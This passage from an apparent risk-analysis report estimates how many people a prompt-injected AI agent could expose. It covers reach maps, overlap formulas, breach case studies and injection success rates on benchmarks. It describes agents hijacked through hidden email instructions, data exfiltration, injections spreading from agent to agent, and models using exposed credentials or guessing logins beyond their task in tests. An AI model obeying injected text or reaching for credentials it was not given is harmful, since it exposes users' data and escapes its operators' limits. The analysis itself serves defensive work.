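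Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority to include exposed credentials that it can find online, but no company can list every password that strangers have published. A worst-case reach calculated from a map is therefore an upper limit only for the links on that map. An agent can reach further through unknown flaws and strangers' credentials.

These models were unusually capable and had fewer safeguards than normal, so the Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about how an ordinary sales assistant would behave. OpenAI's review also found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few more accounts during other tests. A reviewer should still record whether an agent can run code or open connections to the internet. An agent needs at least one of these abilities to use a credential it finds online, and the sales agent has neither.

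## Computing the worst case

To find the worst-case reach, the reviewer assumes that every link on the finished map works, follows all of them from the seed, and counts each person once. This method uses no probabilities, so two reviewers with the same map should get the same number.

### Following every link

The reviewer keeps a list of what the attacker holds, which at first contains only the seed. In each pass through the map, the reviewer adds everything that the items already on the list can open, and stops when a pass adds nothing. If a link needs two things at once, such as a mailbox and a phone, both must be on the list before the link works. Loops in the map can't keep the process running forever, because each item is added only once. An item's distance from the seed, in steps, is the number of the pass that added it.

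For the sales agent, the first pass adds the mailbox, the customer database and the shared drive. The mailbox and database together cover 50,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 = 50,500 people, after subtracting the 1,500 who appear in both. The second pass adds the systems that can be opened with the credentials in the 40 files. These cover 150,000 more people, for a total of 200,500. A third pass adds nothing. The accounts that the employee can reset by email stay off the list because the attacker doesn't have her phone.

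The agent is the only seed, so the amplification factor is 50,500 people exposed per agent in one step and 200,500 in two. The result is more useful when it also shows what kind of data the attacker gets:

| Steps from the agent | Data exposed | People | Running total |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Customer record only | 48,500 | 48,500 |
| 1 | Messages only | 500 | 49,000 |
| 1 | Customer record and messages | 1,500 | 50,500 |
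| 2 | Records in other systems | 150,000 | 200,500 |

Accounts taken over need a separate count from people exposed, because the two are different units. After one step, the attacker can send mail as the employee and edit the database. After two, the attacker can use any accounts that the 40 files give access to. The worst case also includes links that work only if another person or agent complies, but this example assumes they expose no one new.

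The calculation is worth repeating from other seeds. A thief who steals only the token for the shared drive cannot read customer records with it, but can use the credentials in the drive's files to reach 150,000 people, three-quarters of the total. Yet the drive probably looks like the least sensitive of the three connections.

### Many seeds with overlapping lists

An attacker with many seeds will see some people more than once. A company can count the distinct people exactly by merging the lists that its accounts display. An outsider without those lists, such as an insurer, has to estimate the number.

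Suppose a service holds records on N people, and the attacker has s seeds that each show k of those people, drawn at random. For any one person, the chance that a given seed's list leaves her out is 1 − k/N. The chance that all s lists leave her out is (1 − k/N)^s, which is very close to e^(−sk/N) when k is a small share of N. (The constant e is about 2.718.) The attacker sees everyone whom at least one list includes, so the expected number of people exposed is:

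N(1 − e^(−sk/N))

The product sk is the total number of views, including repeats. When sk is far below N, repeats are rare and the number of different people seen is close to sk. When sk equals N, the attacker sees about 63% of the people, and three times as many views raise that to 95%. On the invented website from the first section, 10 stolen accounts gave 500 views of 400 different people. The formula also gives 400 people for a site with about 1,080 members.

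Like the map, the formula assumes that every link works. But it gives an average, so an attacker whose lists overlapped very little would see more people. The only certain upper limit is the smaller of sk and N.

### Testing the formula on 23andMe

The 23andMe breach is a good test because the attacker entered thousands of accounts that could each list up to 1,500 genetic relatives, or 5,000 with some subscriptions. At the lower limit, the commonly cited 14,000 accounts give 21 million views, more than the company's 14.9 million customers, so the certain upper limit is everyone who took part in the DNA Relatives feature. If that was 10 million people, the formula gives about 8.8 million exposed, but the attacker reached only 5.5 million DNA Relatives profiles. The better count of 18,222 accounts gives 27.3 million views and 9.35 million people exposed, which is even further from the actual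 number.

The 10 million is only an assumption, and the true number of participants doesn't appear to be public. It must be at least 6.97 million, the number of people whose DNA Relatives or Family Tree profiles the attacker reached, since Family Tree was part of the same feature. It can't be more than 14.9 million. With 18,222 accounts, the formula gives 6.8 million people at the low end of this range and 12.5 million at the high end. Both are above 5.5 million, so the missing number can't explain the gap. (Counting the Family Tree profiles as well would close it, but only if about 7.1 million people took part and the attacker reached nearly all of them.)

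For the formula to give 5.5 million, each entered account would need a list of about 380 to 600 people, depending on the number of participants, which is a quarter to two-fifths of the 1,500 limit. The accounts therefore exposed about as many people as random lists of that length would have.

Overlap between relatives' lists would lower the total only if the entered accounts were concentrated in certain families or populations. Two cousins' accounts show many of the same people, so their lists overlap more than random lists would, but strangers' lists overlap less. If the attacker enters accounts at random, the two effects cancel out on average.

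Some people appear on far more lists than others, and this does affect how many people the attacker sees. 23andMe tells customers that people with European or Ashkenazi ancestry typically have many matches, while those with Asian or Middle Eastern ancestry tend to have fewer. Suppose that half of 10 million participants received 90% of the 27.3 million views. The attacker would see nearly all of that half but only 42% of the other half, or 7.1 million people in total instead of 9.35 million. For a given number of views, such unevenness can only lower the expected total.

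Exposure also seems to have varied by country. The attacker entered about 0.12% of accounts both in the UK and worldwide, so the seeds seem to have been spread fairly evenly. But the attacker reached the DNA Relatives profiles of 24% of the roughly 495,000 UK customers, compared with 37% of customers worldwide. Either a smaller share of British customers had joined the feature or they appeared on fewer lists.

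The number of views was probably also well below 27.3 million. Many customers would have had lists shorter than the 1,500 limit, and some accounts the attacker entered had not joined DNA Relatives, so they showed no list at all. The copying was also intermittent, and the attacker may not have copied every list in full. The ICO dates the copying to the first half of May, six days in June, about a week from late August, and 20 September. Some subscribers had lists longer than 1,500, which would have raised the number of views.

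Without the lists, nobody can tell how much each cause contributed. But the causes mostly make the formula overestimate, so a forecaster should treat its answer as a high estimate when the links follow family, friendship or work.

### When the shape of the network matters

*Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023) gives a more exact version of the overlap formula that allows people to have different numbers of contacts. It defines *node-observability* as the average share of people in a network whom an attacker can see after compromising a given number at random. This share includes the compromised people. *Edge-observability* is the share of connections between people that the attacker can see.

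In a network of n people with s seeds, someone with d contacts escapes only if none of them is a seed. The exact chance of escaping is C(n−1−d, s) / C(n−1, s), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. The numerator counts the seed choices that avoid her and all her contacts, and the denominator counts those that avoid her. In a large network this chance is close to (1 − s/n)^d. Subtracting it from 1 and averaging over everyone gives the share of people that the attacker can see.

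This calculation does not include her contacts' other friends, so one-step exposure depends only on the size of the network, the number of seeds and the *degree distribution*, which records how many people have each number of contacts. This is why family overlap has no net effect in the 23andMe case. If the attacker had copied every list, a customer on 1,500 lists would have had an 84% chance of exposure, and one on 100 lists about 12%.

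Houssiau and colleagues tested the formula on the Cambridge Analytica quiz. They used 270,000 installers and an adjusted version of the 2011 figures on American users' friends, and calculated that the app could see 68.0 million profiles. Facebook had reported 70.6 million US accounts, a difference of less than 4%. The calculated total is about 250 other people per installer, near the top of the range implied by the Federal Trade Commission's figures. The chance of exposure was 12.3% for someone with 100 friends and 48.2% for someone with 500.

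The close match is good evidence that the formula handles overlap well on a friendship network, but little evidence of how much the app actually took. Facebook's own total assumed the longest possible friend lists, so the test compares two estimates of what the app could reach. It is also a single case, as Houssiau and colleagues point out, and they had to assume that the installers were a random sample of users.

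They also tested whether limiting the number of friends would help. A cap of 1,000 would affect 3% of users and lower the share of exposed profiles only from 32.9% to 32.6%. A cap of 250 would affect about half of all users and still leave 24.3% of profiles exposed. Most of the exposure comes from people with ordinary friend lists, because there are so many of them.

With more than one step, the shape of the network does matter, because of hubs and tight groups like those on Facebook. Additional steps can also matter more than additional seeds. An earlier version of the study, *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2018), used a month of call and text records from 1.4 million customers of a phone company to calculate what share of the communications an observer could see by monitoring 1% of the phones, or 14,000. With one step, the share is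 always about 2%, whatever the network's shape, because each communication has two ends and monitoring either one is enough. If the observer could also collect the records of everyone those phones had contacted, the share rose to 46%. With another step, it was 98%.

American intelligence agencies could once collect phone records up to three of these steps from a suspect, and later only two. One week of records gave 32% in two steps, compared with 46% for a month, presumably because people contact more numbers over a month.

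The 2023 version of the study reports that an observer monitoring only 140 phones, or 0.01% of the total, could see 18.6% of communications in two steps and 86.6% in three. Monitoring a hundred times as many phones multiplies the two-step share by about 2.5, while adding a third step multiplies it by almost five. The 18.6% is surprisingly high, because the average customer had fewer than nine contacts. If the 140 phones and their contacts were all average, they would reveal only about 0.2% of the connections in two steps. A few phone numbers with enormous contact lists must account for most of the difference.

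Both versions assume the compromised people are a random sample. An attacker who can choose seeds would start with the hubs, so the worst case for a given number of seeds is higher than these averages.

### Heat-ray and the permissions worth removing

The observer in the phone study only reads records, whereas the attacker in *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) takes over computers. The paper studies chains of these takeovers inside a large organisation, called identity snowballs, and looks for the permissions that make them possible. When an employee logs in to a computer, the computer receives a ticket that lets it act on her behalf. An attacker who controls the computer can use her ticket to take over every other machine where she has administrator rights. Other people then log in to those machines, and the attacker uses their tickets in the same way.

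The researchers mapped this for an organisation with almost 200,000 computers, using logs from eight and a half days in March 2007. Each of the map's 351,919 points was a machine, an account or a group of accounts, and about 4.5 million links connected them. The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had logged in to, and calculated the worst-case reach from each. An attacker who started from any one of 981 of these machines could take over more than 1,000 others. The researchers kept the exact numbers above 1,000 confidential.

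The Heat-ray software searches for a small set of links whose removal would split the map into large separate parts. It traces the shortest routes from a sample of starting points and counts how many use each link. An administrator then accepts or rejects the proposed removals, and the software learns from those decisions which kinds of permission people can do without. The first round produced 78 changes, which cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 to 453. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours, 41 remained.

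Many of the most valuable changes removed administrator rights from groups with thousands of members or fixed automated scripts that logged in to many machines with one powerful account. Most of the later changes stopped administrators from logging in to machines unnecessarily, because each login left a powerful ticket where an attacker could find it.

Simpler rules worked much less well than Heat-ray. One rule ranked groups by their number of members multiplied by the number of machines they could administer. It identified 167 groups whose rights could be removed, slightly more than Heat-ray found, but removing those rights still left over 500 of the 1,000 starting points dangerous. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each left more than 770. Using both rules together left about 240, almost six times as many as Heat-ray. A permission that looks minor by itself can be the only connection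 between two large parts of an organisation.

The calculation assumes the worst case, that everyone who logged in to a machine during the study will do so again. To test how much the result depended on this, the researchers assumed the opposite, that no login ever recurs and that every ticket disappears immediately after use. From a typical starting point, the attacker could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

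The drop from 981 to 41 is also calculated from the map, not measured in actual attacks, and it comes from one organisation almost 20 years ago. But the method doesn't depend on what the links are, so a company with hundreds of agents could use it on the agents' tokens and shared credentials.

### Definitions of blast radius for agents

Definitions of an agent's blast radius, or worst-case reach, differ in what they cover. In Muruaga's formal definition, the operator scores each resource from 0 to 1 by how much damage its misuse could do, and gives the agent a damage budget for the session. The agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources within its scope whose individual scores do not exceed its remaining budget.

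Suppose the sales agent has a budget of 0.5, the database scores 0.6, and the mailbox and drive score 0.3 each. The database is outside the blast radius because its score exceeds the budget. The mailbox and drive are both inside, but the agent can't use both, because using one leaves only 0.2. The blast radius therefore includes everything an attacker could reach next, which can be more than the attacker could reach in total.

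Muruaga proves that this set can't grow when one agent delegates work to another, which delegates to a third. Each agent's scope can be no wider than that of the agent above it, and each agent inherits the spending so far. An attacker who takes over an agent at the end of the chain can therefore reach no more than the agents above it could. The proof assumes that software outside the model enforces the scopes and budgets, and that the attacker can't compromise that software.

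This definition leaves out credentials that the agent finds. The sales agent's scope includes the drive but not the systems that the 40 files give access to, so even an unlimited budget would give a blast radius of 50,500 people. The "effective authority" of Parkinson and colleagues includes operations through any credential within reach, which raises the figure to 200,500. The narrower definition is sensible for deciding what the agent's own tools should permit, but the broader one is better for estimating what a compromise could expose, since an attacker who receives a password by email can use it without being limited by any agent's budget.

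*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) also bases the blast radius on effective capabilities, and adds that a warning in the agent's prompt removes none of them. Its example is a database incident in which the main data and the recovery data were both within reach. Counting people would miss that danger, because a backup usually holds data about the same people as the original. When an agent can delete data, the reviewer should therefore also check whether any copy is outside its reach.

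Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. They imagine an agent told to run an arbitrary program and delete everything if the program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent was safe could also tell whether any program would finish, which is known to be impossible. They conclude that fixed permissions cannot properly govern agents, since the same permission to read email lets an agent summarise a meeting or collect password-reset links.

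The proof is about predicting what an agent will do, which a worst-case calculation doesn't require. The calculation counts both uses of the mailbox because the permission allows both. If an agent has no tool or credential that can delete a file, a reviewer can rule out deletion without knowing how the agent reasons. But Shi and colleagues are right that permissions alone can't show how likely an agent is to misuse its access.

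### Whether worst cases are too large to use

At Composio, the worst case was more than 300 times the confirmed loss. A company that bought insurance or hired staff based on such a figure would waste a lot of money. The worst case also doesn't help anyone choose between two companies that each keep all their customers' tokens in one place, because it is likely to be "everything" for both.

There is also no standard discount that would turn a worst case into a forecast. Attackers reached 0.3% of the connections at Composio, perhaps a fifth of the organisations that had connected Gainsight to Salesforce, and 47% of all customers at 23andMe. The 23andMe share was larger among customers who could have appeared on a list. Estimating likely damage requires information about which links are likely to work and how quickly someone will stop the attack.

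A worst case is still useful for comparing designs. If Composio divided its connections equally among 100 separate stores, and access to one gave no access to the others, a break-in at one store could reach at most 17,000 connections instead of 1.7 million. Dividing the connections might not have changed the outcome in May 2026, because the 5,042 stolen connections would fit in a single store. But it would limit a more thorough attacker, so the divided design is safer in this respect no matter how likely such an attacker is.

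The reviewer can also find single points of failure by removing each item from the map on its own and recalculating the total. Removing the sales agent's access to the customer database would lower the worst case from 200,500 people to 152,000. Hiding old messages would lower it only to 200,000, because most correspondents are also in the database. Removing the credentials from the 40 files would lower it to 50,500, and the agent doesn't need those credentials for its work. This ranking would hold even if a real attack reached only 1% of each group, but it could change if some links were much more likely to work than others. It also treats every record as equally sensitive, so 500 people's private messages might deserve more protection than the count alone would justify.

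In the first days after a breach, a worst case can be a better guide to the eventual total than the confirmed count. In its *Report a personal data breach* form, the ICO asks companies that don't know how many people are affected to estimate the maximum possible number or give their total customer base. In October 2023, 23andMe left that field blank and reported 1,103,647 people. That was less than a sixth of the eventual total, whereas its customer base of 14.9 million was about twice the total.

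## Estimating the likely damage

The sales agent's worst case of 200,500 people assumes that every link works. To estimate the likely damage, the reviewer gives each link a probability of working and lists each possible outcome with its probability.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the sales agent by emailing it hidden instructions. The reviewer assumes a 50% chance that the attacker gets the data the agent can open directly. The theft might fail if, for example, the employee notices odd messages in her sent mail. If it succeeds, the reviewer assumes a 20% chance that the attacker goes on to use the credentials in the 40 files. Neither percentage is based on measurements.

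| Outcome | Calculation | Chance | People exposed |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The attacker gets nothing | 1 − 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Directly reachable data only | 0.5 × 0.8 | 40% | 50,500 |
| Other systems as well | 0.5 × 0.2 | 10% | 200,500 |

The mean is 0.4 × 50,500 + 0.1 × 200,500 = 40,250 people exposed per takeover of the agent.

Of the three outcomes, perhaps only the middle one is close to the mean of 40,250. An insurer covering hundreds of similar agents could use the mean, because good and bad outcomes would roughly average out. A company with one agent has a 50% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing five times the mean. That worst outcome accounts for half of the mean. A company that could cope with notifying 50,000 people might not survive having to notify 200,000, so it needs to know the chance of each.

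The example counts either all or none of the 150,000 people in the other systems. In practice, some of the 40 credentials would probably work and others wouldn't, so outcomes between 50,500 and 200,500 would also be possible.

### Where the probabilities come from

The 20% estimate partly reflects missing information. The company can check today which of the 40 credentials still work, and if none do, the estimate drops to zero. If some do, it is still uncertain whether an attacker would notice and use them before someone cancels them.

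Evidence for the 50% has to come from tests that start after the takeover. Muruaga ran such a test by inserting the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted. Without added protection, 75–100% of the attempts to send data out succeeded, depending on the type of work. The sales agent's true figure could be lower, because a simulation has no employee who might notice the theft and interrupt it.

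The table also leaves out how often an attacker takes over the agent. That depends on how many attacks arrive, which the company can partly learn from its own mail, and on how often they succeed, which developers and security firms measure.

Shi and colleagues object that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance. This applies to a success rate, which predicts what the agent will do. But an estimate only has to be roughly right about how often something happens, much as a fire insurer doesn't need to know which house will burn. Their point about context is harder to answer, because an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read, and an attacker can choose that text. A rate measured with one set of attacks may therefore be badly wrong for another.

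### What AgentDojo and InjecAgent test

Researchers have used two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, to measure how often agents follow injected instructions. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools for office work, banking, travel booking or Slack, and a job such as paying a bill. Something the agent reads while doing the job contains an attacker's instruction, such as to send money to a different account. The software checks whether the agent finished the user's job and whether it did what the attacker wanted. The version Muruaga used has 949 pairs of a job and an attack.

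InjecAgent is simpler. It shows the model a tool's response that already contains the injected instruction and checks whether the model follows it. In some cases the attacker wants immediate harm, such as an unauthorised payment. In the 544 data-stealing cases, the agent has to fetch private data and then send it to the attacker. These cases are the closest to what an attacker would want from the sales agent.

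Both benchmarks rely on attacks that have been public for years. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may handle them well and still be vulnerable to new ones. A good score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an agent would resist new text written specifically for it by an attacker.

### Success rates for current models

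Much of the newer evidence comes from public red-teaming competitions, in which people attack AI systems with permission to find weaknesses. Gray Swan, a company that runs such competitions, worked with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers to turn the results into a benchmark. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models.

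Anthropic reported results on this benchmark in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document describing the model's abilities and risks. Against Fable 5.1, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, the most resistant was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

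OpenAI's own tests give higher rates for a single attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in material that agents process succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, three versions of the same model. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of such attacks, so 2.87% succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). OpenAI also reported 99.99% resistance to direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious instruction. The 97.13% score is the better basis for estimating the risk to the sales agent, because the agent's attackers are outsiders who send it email.

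The security company PromptArmor has tested newer models with *FrontierBreach*, which adds attacks modelled on real ones to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The results are labelled "k=5", which presumably means five attempts at each case. Attacks succeeded in 10.0% of cases against Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 2.4% against Gemini 4 Carbon. The 95% confidence intervals for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap, so the test doesn't clearly show which is more vulnerable. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises that its benchmark breaks models that other benchmarks don't, so its attacks are probably harder than average.

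| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by Anthropic | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Same | 15 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks, reported by Cross | 1 | 2.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Office tasks, PromptArmor | k=5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Same | k=5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
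| GPT-6 Astra | Same | k=5 | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Same | k=5 | 2.4% ± 2.2 |

Opus 5's rate is twice as high on PromptArmor's office tasks as on Gray Swan's benchmark, apparently with only a third as many attempts. The confidence intervals cover only chance variation within each test, so they are far too narrow to describe the uncertainty about a real agent.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker whose first email fails can send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

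1 − (1 − p)^n

If the success rate is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the success rate is 0.1%, the chance is just under 10% after 100 attempts and about 63% after 1,000.

If the sales agent received 100 malicious emails a year and each had a 0.1% chance of taking it over, the chance of at least one takeover during the year would be 9.5%. Multiplying this by the chances in the first table gives about a 3.8% chance per year of exposing 50,500 people and just under a 1% chance of exposing 200,500. The mean number of people exposed falls to about 3,800 a year, counting only the first takeover.

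Real attempts are rarely independent. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on the older Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time. The formula gives an 8.6% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but Anthropic reports 6.5%.

The gap is far larger in a coding test that Anthropic describes in the same document. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 40 scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the odds of all 200 failing in a given scenario would be less than one in 200 million, but this happened in nine of the 40. Some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others, so extra attempts in the hard ones achieve little.

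A company runs one particular agent, which may be one that is easy to attack. For a persistent attacker, the share of scenarios that failed at least once (31 of 40) is a better guide than the 9.26% figure.

Attackers can also repeat an attempt by sending one email to many companies. Anthropic gives the example of a message that is sent to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. Many of the agents may run on the same model, so these attempts are even less independent than repeated attacks on one agent. The email might fail everywhere or succeed in hundreds of places at once.

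### A determined attacker and an ordinary day

Benchmark rates can be far lower than the success rate of a well-prepared attacker. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios. The attack success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5, reversing which model looked safer. A published rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model, and nobody can know in advance how good the next attacker will be.

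The same tests can greatly overstate the danger in ordinary use. Gray Swan trained both versions of Shade on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. The tests also ran without some safeguards that Anthropic's products normally include.

Every benchmark case contains an attack, while most of the sales agent's email comes from customers asking about prices. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attempts succeed, not the probability of a breach. Multiplying a 2.87% success rate by the number of all the agent's emails would therefore greatly overestimate the number of successful attacks. The reviewer should multiply it by the number of malicious emails, and use a higher rate if someone has a reason to target this company.

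### Links that fail together

Two links may depend on the same model, vendor or password. If so, one failure can open both, and multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance of a large loss.

Suppose a company has two agents, each with a 10% chance of takeover in a year and access to the records of 50,000 different people. If the takeovers are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the agents always fail together, it is 10%. In between, suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared failure that opens both agents, and separate causes bring each agent's total to 10%:

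| Agents taken over | Independent | Partly shared cause | Always together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 81% | 85.3% | 90% |
| One | 18% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Both | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |

The mean number of people exposed is 10,000 in all three columns. As the agents become more dependent, the chance that no one is exposed rises, but the chance that all 100,000 people are exposed rises tenfold, so a company that looks only at the mean will miss the difference.

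Agents that run on different models may not be independent. For safety reasons, Anthropic's service passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. Anthropic reports that all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in that test came through Opus 4.8. Two companies using Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would therefore have shared this weakness. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests itself and resisted every attack in them, but those attacks may have been milder than the ones passed to Opus 4.8.

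Safeguards can fail together too. Anthropic uses one safeguard to inspect what an agent reads and another to block dangerous actions, and says an attack would have to defeat both independently. If each missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But an attacker who can practise against both will look for text that neither catches, and the figure could then be close to 10%.

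Dependence also affects chains, in which one step has to succeed before the attacker can try the next. The 20% in the example is the chance that the attacker uses the credentials *given that* they have already stolen the directly reachable data. The share of all takeovers that end with someone using the credentials is 10%, because half of attackers complete the first step and 20% of those go on to use the credentials. A reviewer who multiplied that 10% by the 50% would count the first step twice and get 5%, half the correct chance of the largest loss. Attackers who complete the first step are also likely to be more skilled than average, so a rate measured on all attackers will be too low for the second step.

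### Exercises, decoys and past incidents

The most direct check is to authorise a tester to attack a copy of the agent loaded with invented records. The company needs permission from any vendor whose systems the tester will touch. The tester should record separately whether each link worked, because an exercise that stops at the first obstacle doesn't test the later links. To test those links, the company can give the tester control of the agent and see how far they get.

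Suppose the tester obtains the directly reachable data 20 times and successfully uses the planted credentials in four. That matches the assumed 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%. Even this interval is too narrow if the tester used the same method each time, because the 20 trials were then not fully independent.

Exercises are a poor way to estimate the chance of rare events. When n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 3/n. Showing that an email has less than a 0.1% chance of taking over the agent would therefore require about 3,000 failed attempts. Anthropic tested browser agents with its strongest safeguards on and recorded no successes against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Treating all 1,100 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3%. If attempts in the same scenario mostly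 repeat each other, there are effectively only 110 trials and the limit is nearly 3%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

The company can keep testing a link after the exercise ends by planting decoy credentials, which are fake passwords or keys that open nothing and alert the company when anyone tries to use them. A few decoys among the sales agent's 40 files could reveal that someone has found the real credentials. The absence of an alert is only weak evidence of safety, because an attacker who copies the files may recognise the decoys or use only some of the credentials.

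An alert doesn't prove there is an attacker either. When Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that required a login but supplied no credentials, every model tried to guess them in every run. An agent with access to the decoys and a login tool might well try one without an outsider prompting it. The company would still want to know if it did.

Past incidents can show whether an estimate is far too high or too low. In the example, the average loss when the attacker gets anything is 80,500 people, or 40% of the worst case. The shares that attackers reached at Composio, Gainsight and 23andMe ranged from 0.3% to 47%, so the example's 40% is towards the top of that range. This is a loose check, because public cases are not a fair sample and the three shares measure different things.

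A stricter check is to apply the method to an old breach using only what the company could have known beforehand. The overlap formula failed this kind of test on the 23andMe breach because its estimate was too high. If a method's estimates are consistently too high or consistently too low, a reviewer can correct for it.

Cross cites an IBM estimate that breaches from prompt injection cost $5.89 million on average. That average covers only breaches that happened, so it can't be used to judge how likely a breach is, and a few very expensive cases may have raised it.

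### Presenting a range

A figure such as 40,250 looks much more exact than the guesses behind it. When data are thin, the reviewer can repeat the calculation with low and high values for each assumption and show the results next to each other. Here the chance of getting the directly reachable data varies from 25% to 75%, and the chance of then using the credentials from 5% to 50%:

| Assumptions | Gets direct data | Then uses credentials | Chance of exposing 200,500 people | Mean people exposed |
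|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 14,500 |
| Central | 50% | 20% | 10% | 40,250 |
| High | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 94,125 |

The reviewer could reasonably tell the company's managers that a takeover of the agent would expose about 40,000 people on average, with a plausible range of 15,000 to 94,000, and that the chance of exposing 200,500 is between 1% and 38%. The reviewer should add that these ranges come from judgement and are not confidence intervals.

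The low and high rows assume that both guesses are wrong in the same direction. That can easily happen when one optimistic person makes both guesses. If two people make them from separate evidence, errors in opposite directions are just as likely, and the true range is probably narrower.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which is more worth investigating. The chance of the largest loss ranges from 5% to 15% when only the first assumption varies, and from 2.5% to 25% when only the second does. The company would therefore learn more about its risk of a very large loss by checking the 40 credentials than by running more injection tests, and checking them is also much cheaper.

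## When each takeover causes more takeovers

The estimate of 40,250 people exposed includes only those exposed through the sales agent's own access. But the agent can also send email, and some recipients use agents that read their mail. If one of those agents follows instructions in the message, the attacker controls a second agent, which can email more people.

Suppose the hijacked sales agent writes to 20 people before someone stops it. Of these people, 30% use an agent that reads the message, and the message hijacks 10% of those agents. That gives a reproduction number, R, of 0.6 new takeovers per takeover:

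R = 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6

If each hijacked agent causes 0.6 more takeovers on average, the first takeover (the seed) is followed by 0.6 more, then 0.36, and so on. Including the seed, the average total is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 takeovers. The amplification factor leaves out the seed, so it is 1.5 takeovers per seed.

If the message hijacks 20% of the agents that read it, R doubles to 1.2. The average total is then 32 agents after ten rounds and 225 after twenty, and it keeps growing until the attacker runs out of new agents or someone intervenes. Halving the original 10% success rate would lower the total only from 2.5 agents to 1.4. Changes in the success rate therefore matter most when R is close to 1.

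The number of messages matters as much. The sales agent has 2,000 correspondents in its mailbox, and if it wrote to all of them, R would be 60. Anthropic reported that single attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. Even if the message hijacked only that share of the agents that read it, R would still be 0.6.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that every hijacked agent writes to 20 people whom no other hijacked agent has contacted. Colleagues share many contacts, so R usually falls as an attack moves through a close-knit group. The formula also assumes that the success rate stays constant, but an email provider might start blocking the message. It doesn't show how fast the attack spreads, because a round could take seconds if agents act on new mail automatically, or days if they wait for a person's approval.

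R is an average, and individual attacks vary widely. If each of the 20 recipients' agents independently has a 3% chance of being hijacked, the attack has a 54% chance of stopping at the sales agent. When R is 1.2, about two-thirds of attacks that start from a single agent still die out by chance, so an attack that stops by itself is weak evidence that R is below 1. If the attacker starts with ten agents, with R still at 1.2, the attack has only about a 2% chance of dying out.

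### When a few accounts have most of the contacts

Suppose 1% of the accounts in a large network are hubs, such as mailboxes that send announcements, and each hub writes to 1,000 ordinary accounts. Each ordinary account writes to nine other ordinary accounts and one hub. The average account then writes to about 20 others. If each message has a 3% chance of causing a takeover, an estimate of R based on this average is 0.6, which would mean the attack dies out.

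In fact it can keep growing. Taking over an ordinary account leads directly to an average of 9 × 0.03 = 0.27 takeovers of other ordinary accounts. It also has a 3% chance of leading to the takeover of a hub, which then takes over 30 ordinary accounts, adding another 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 on average. Each ordinary account taken over therefore leads to an average of 1.17 more.

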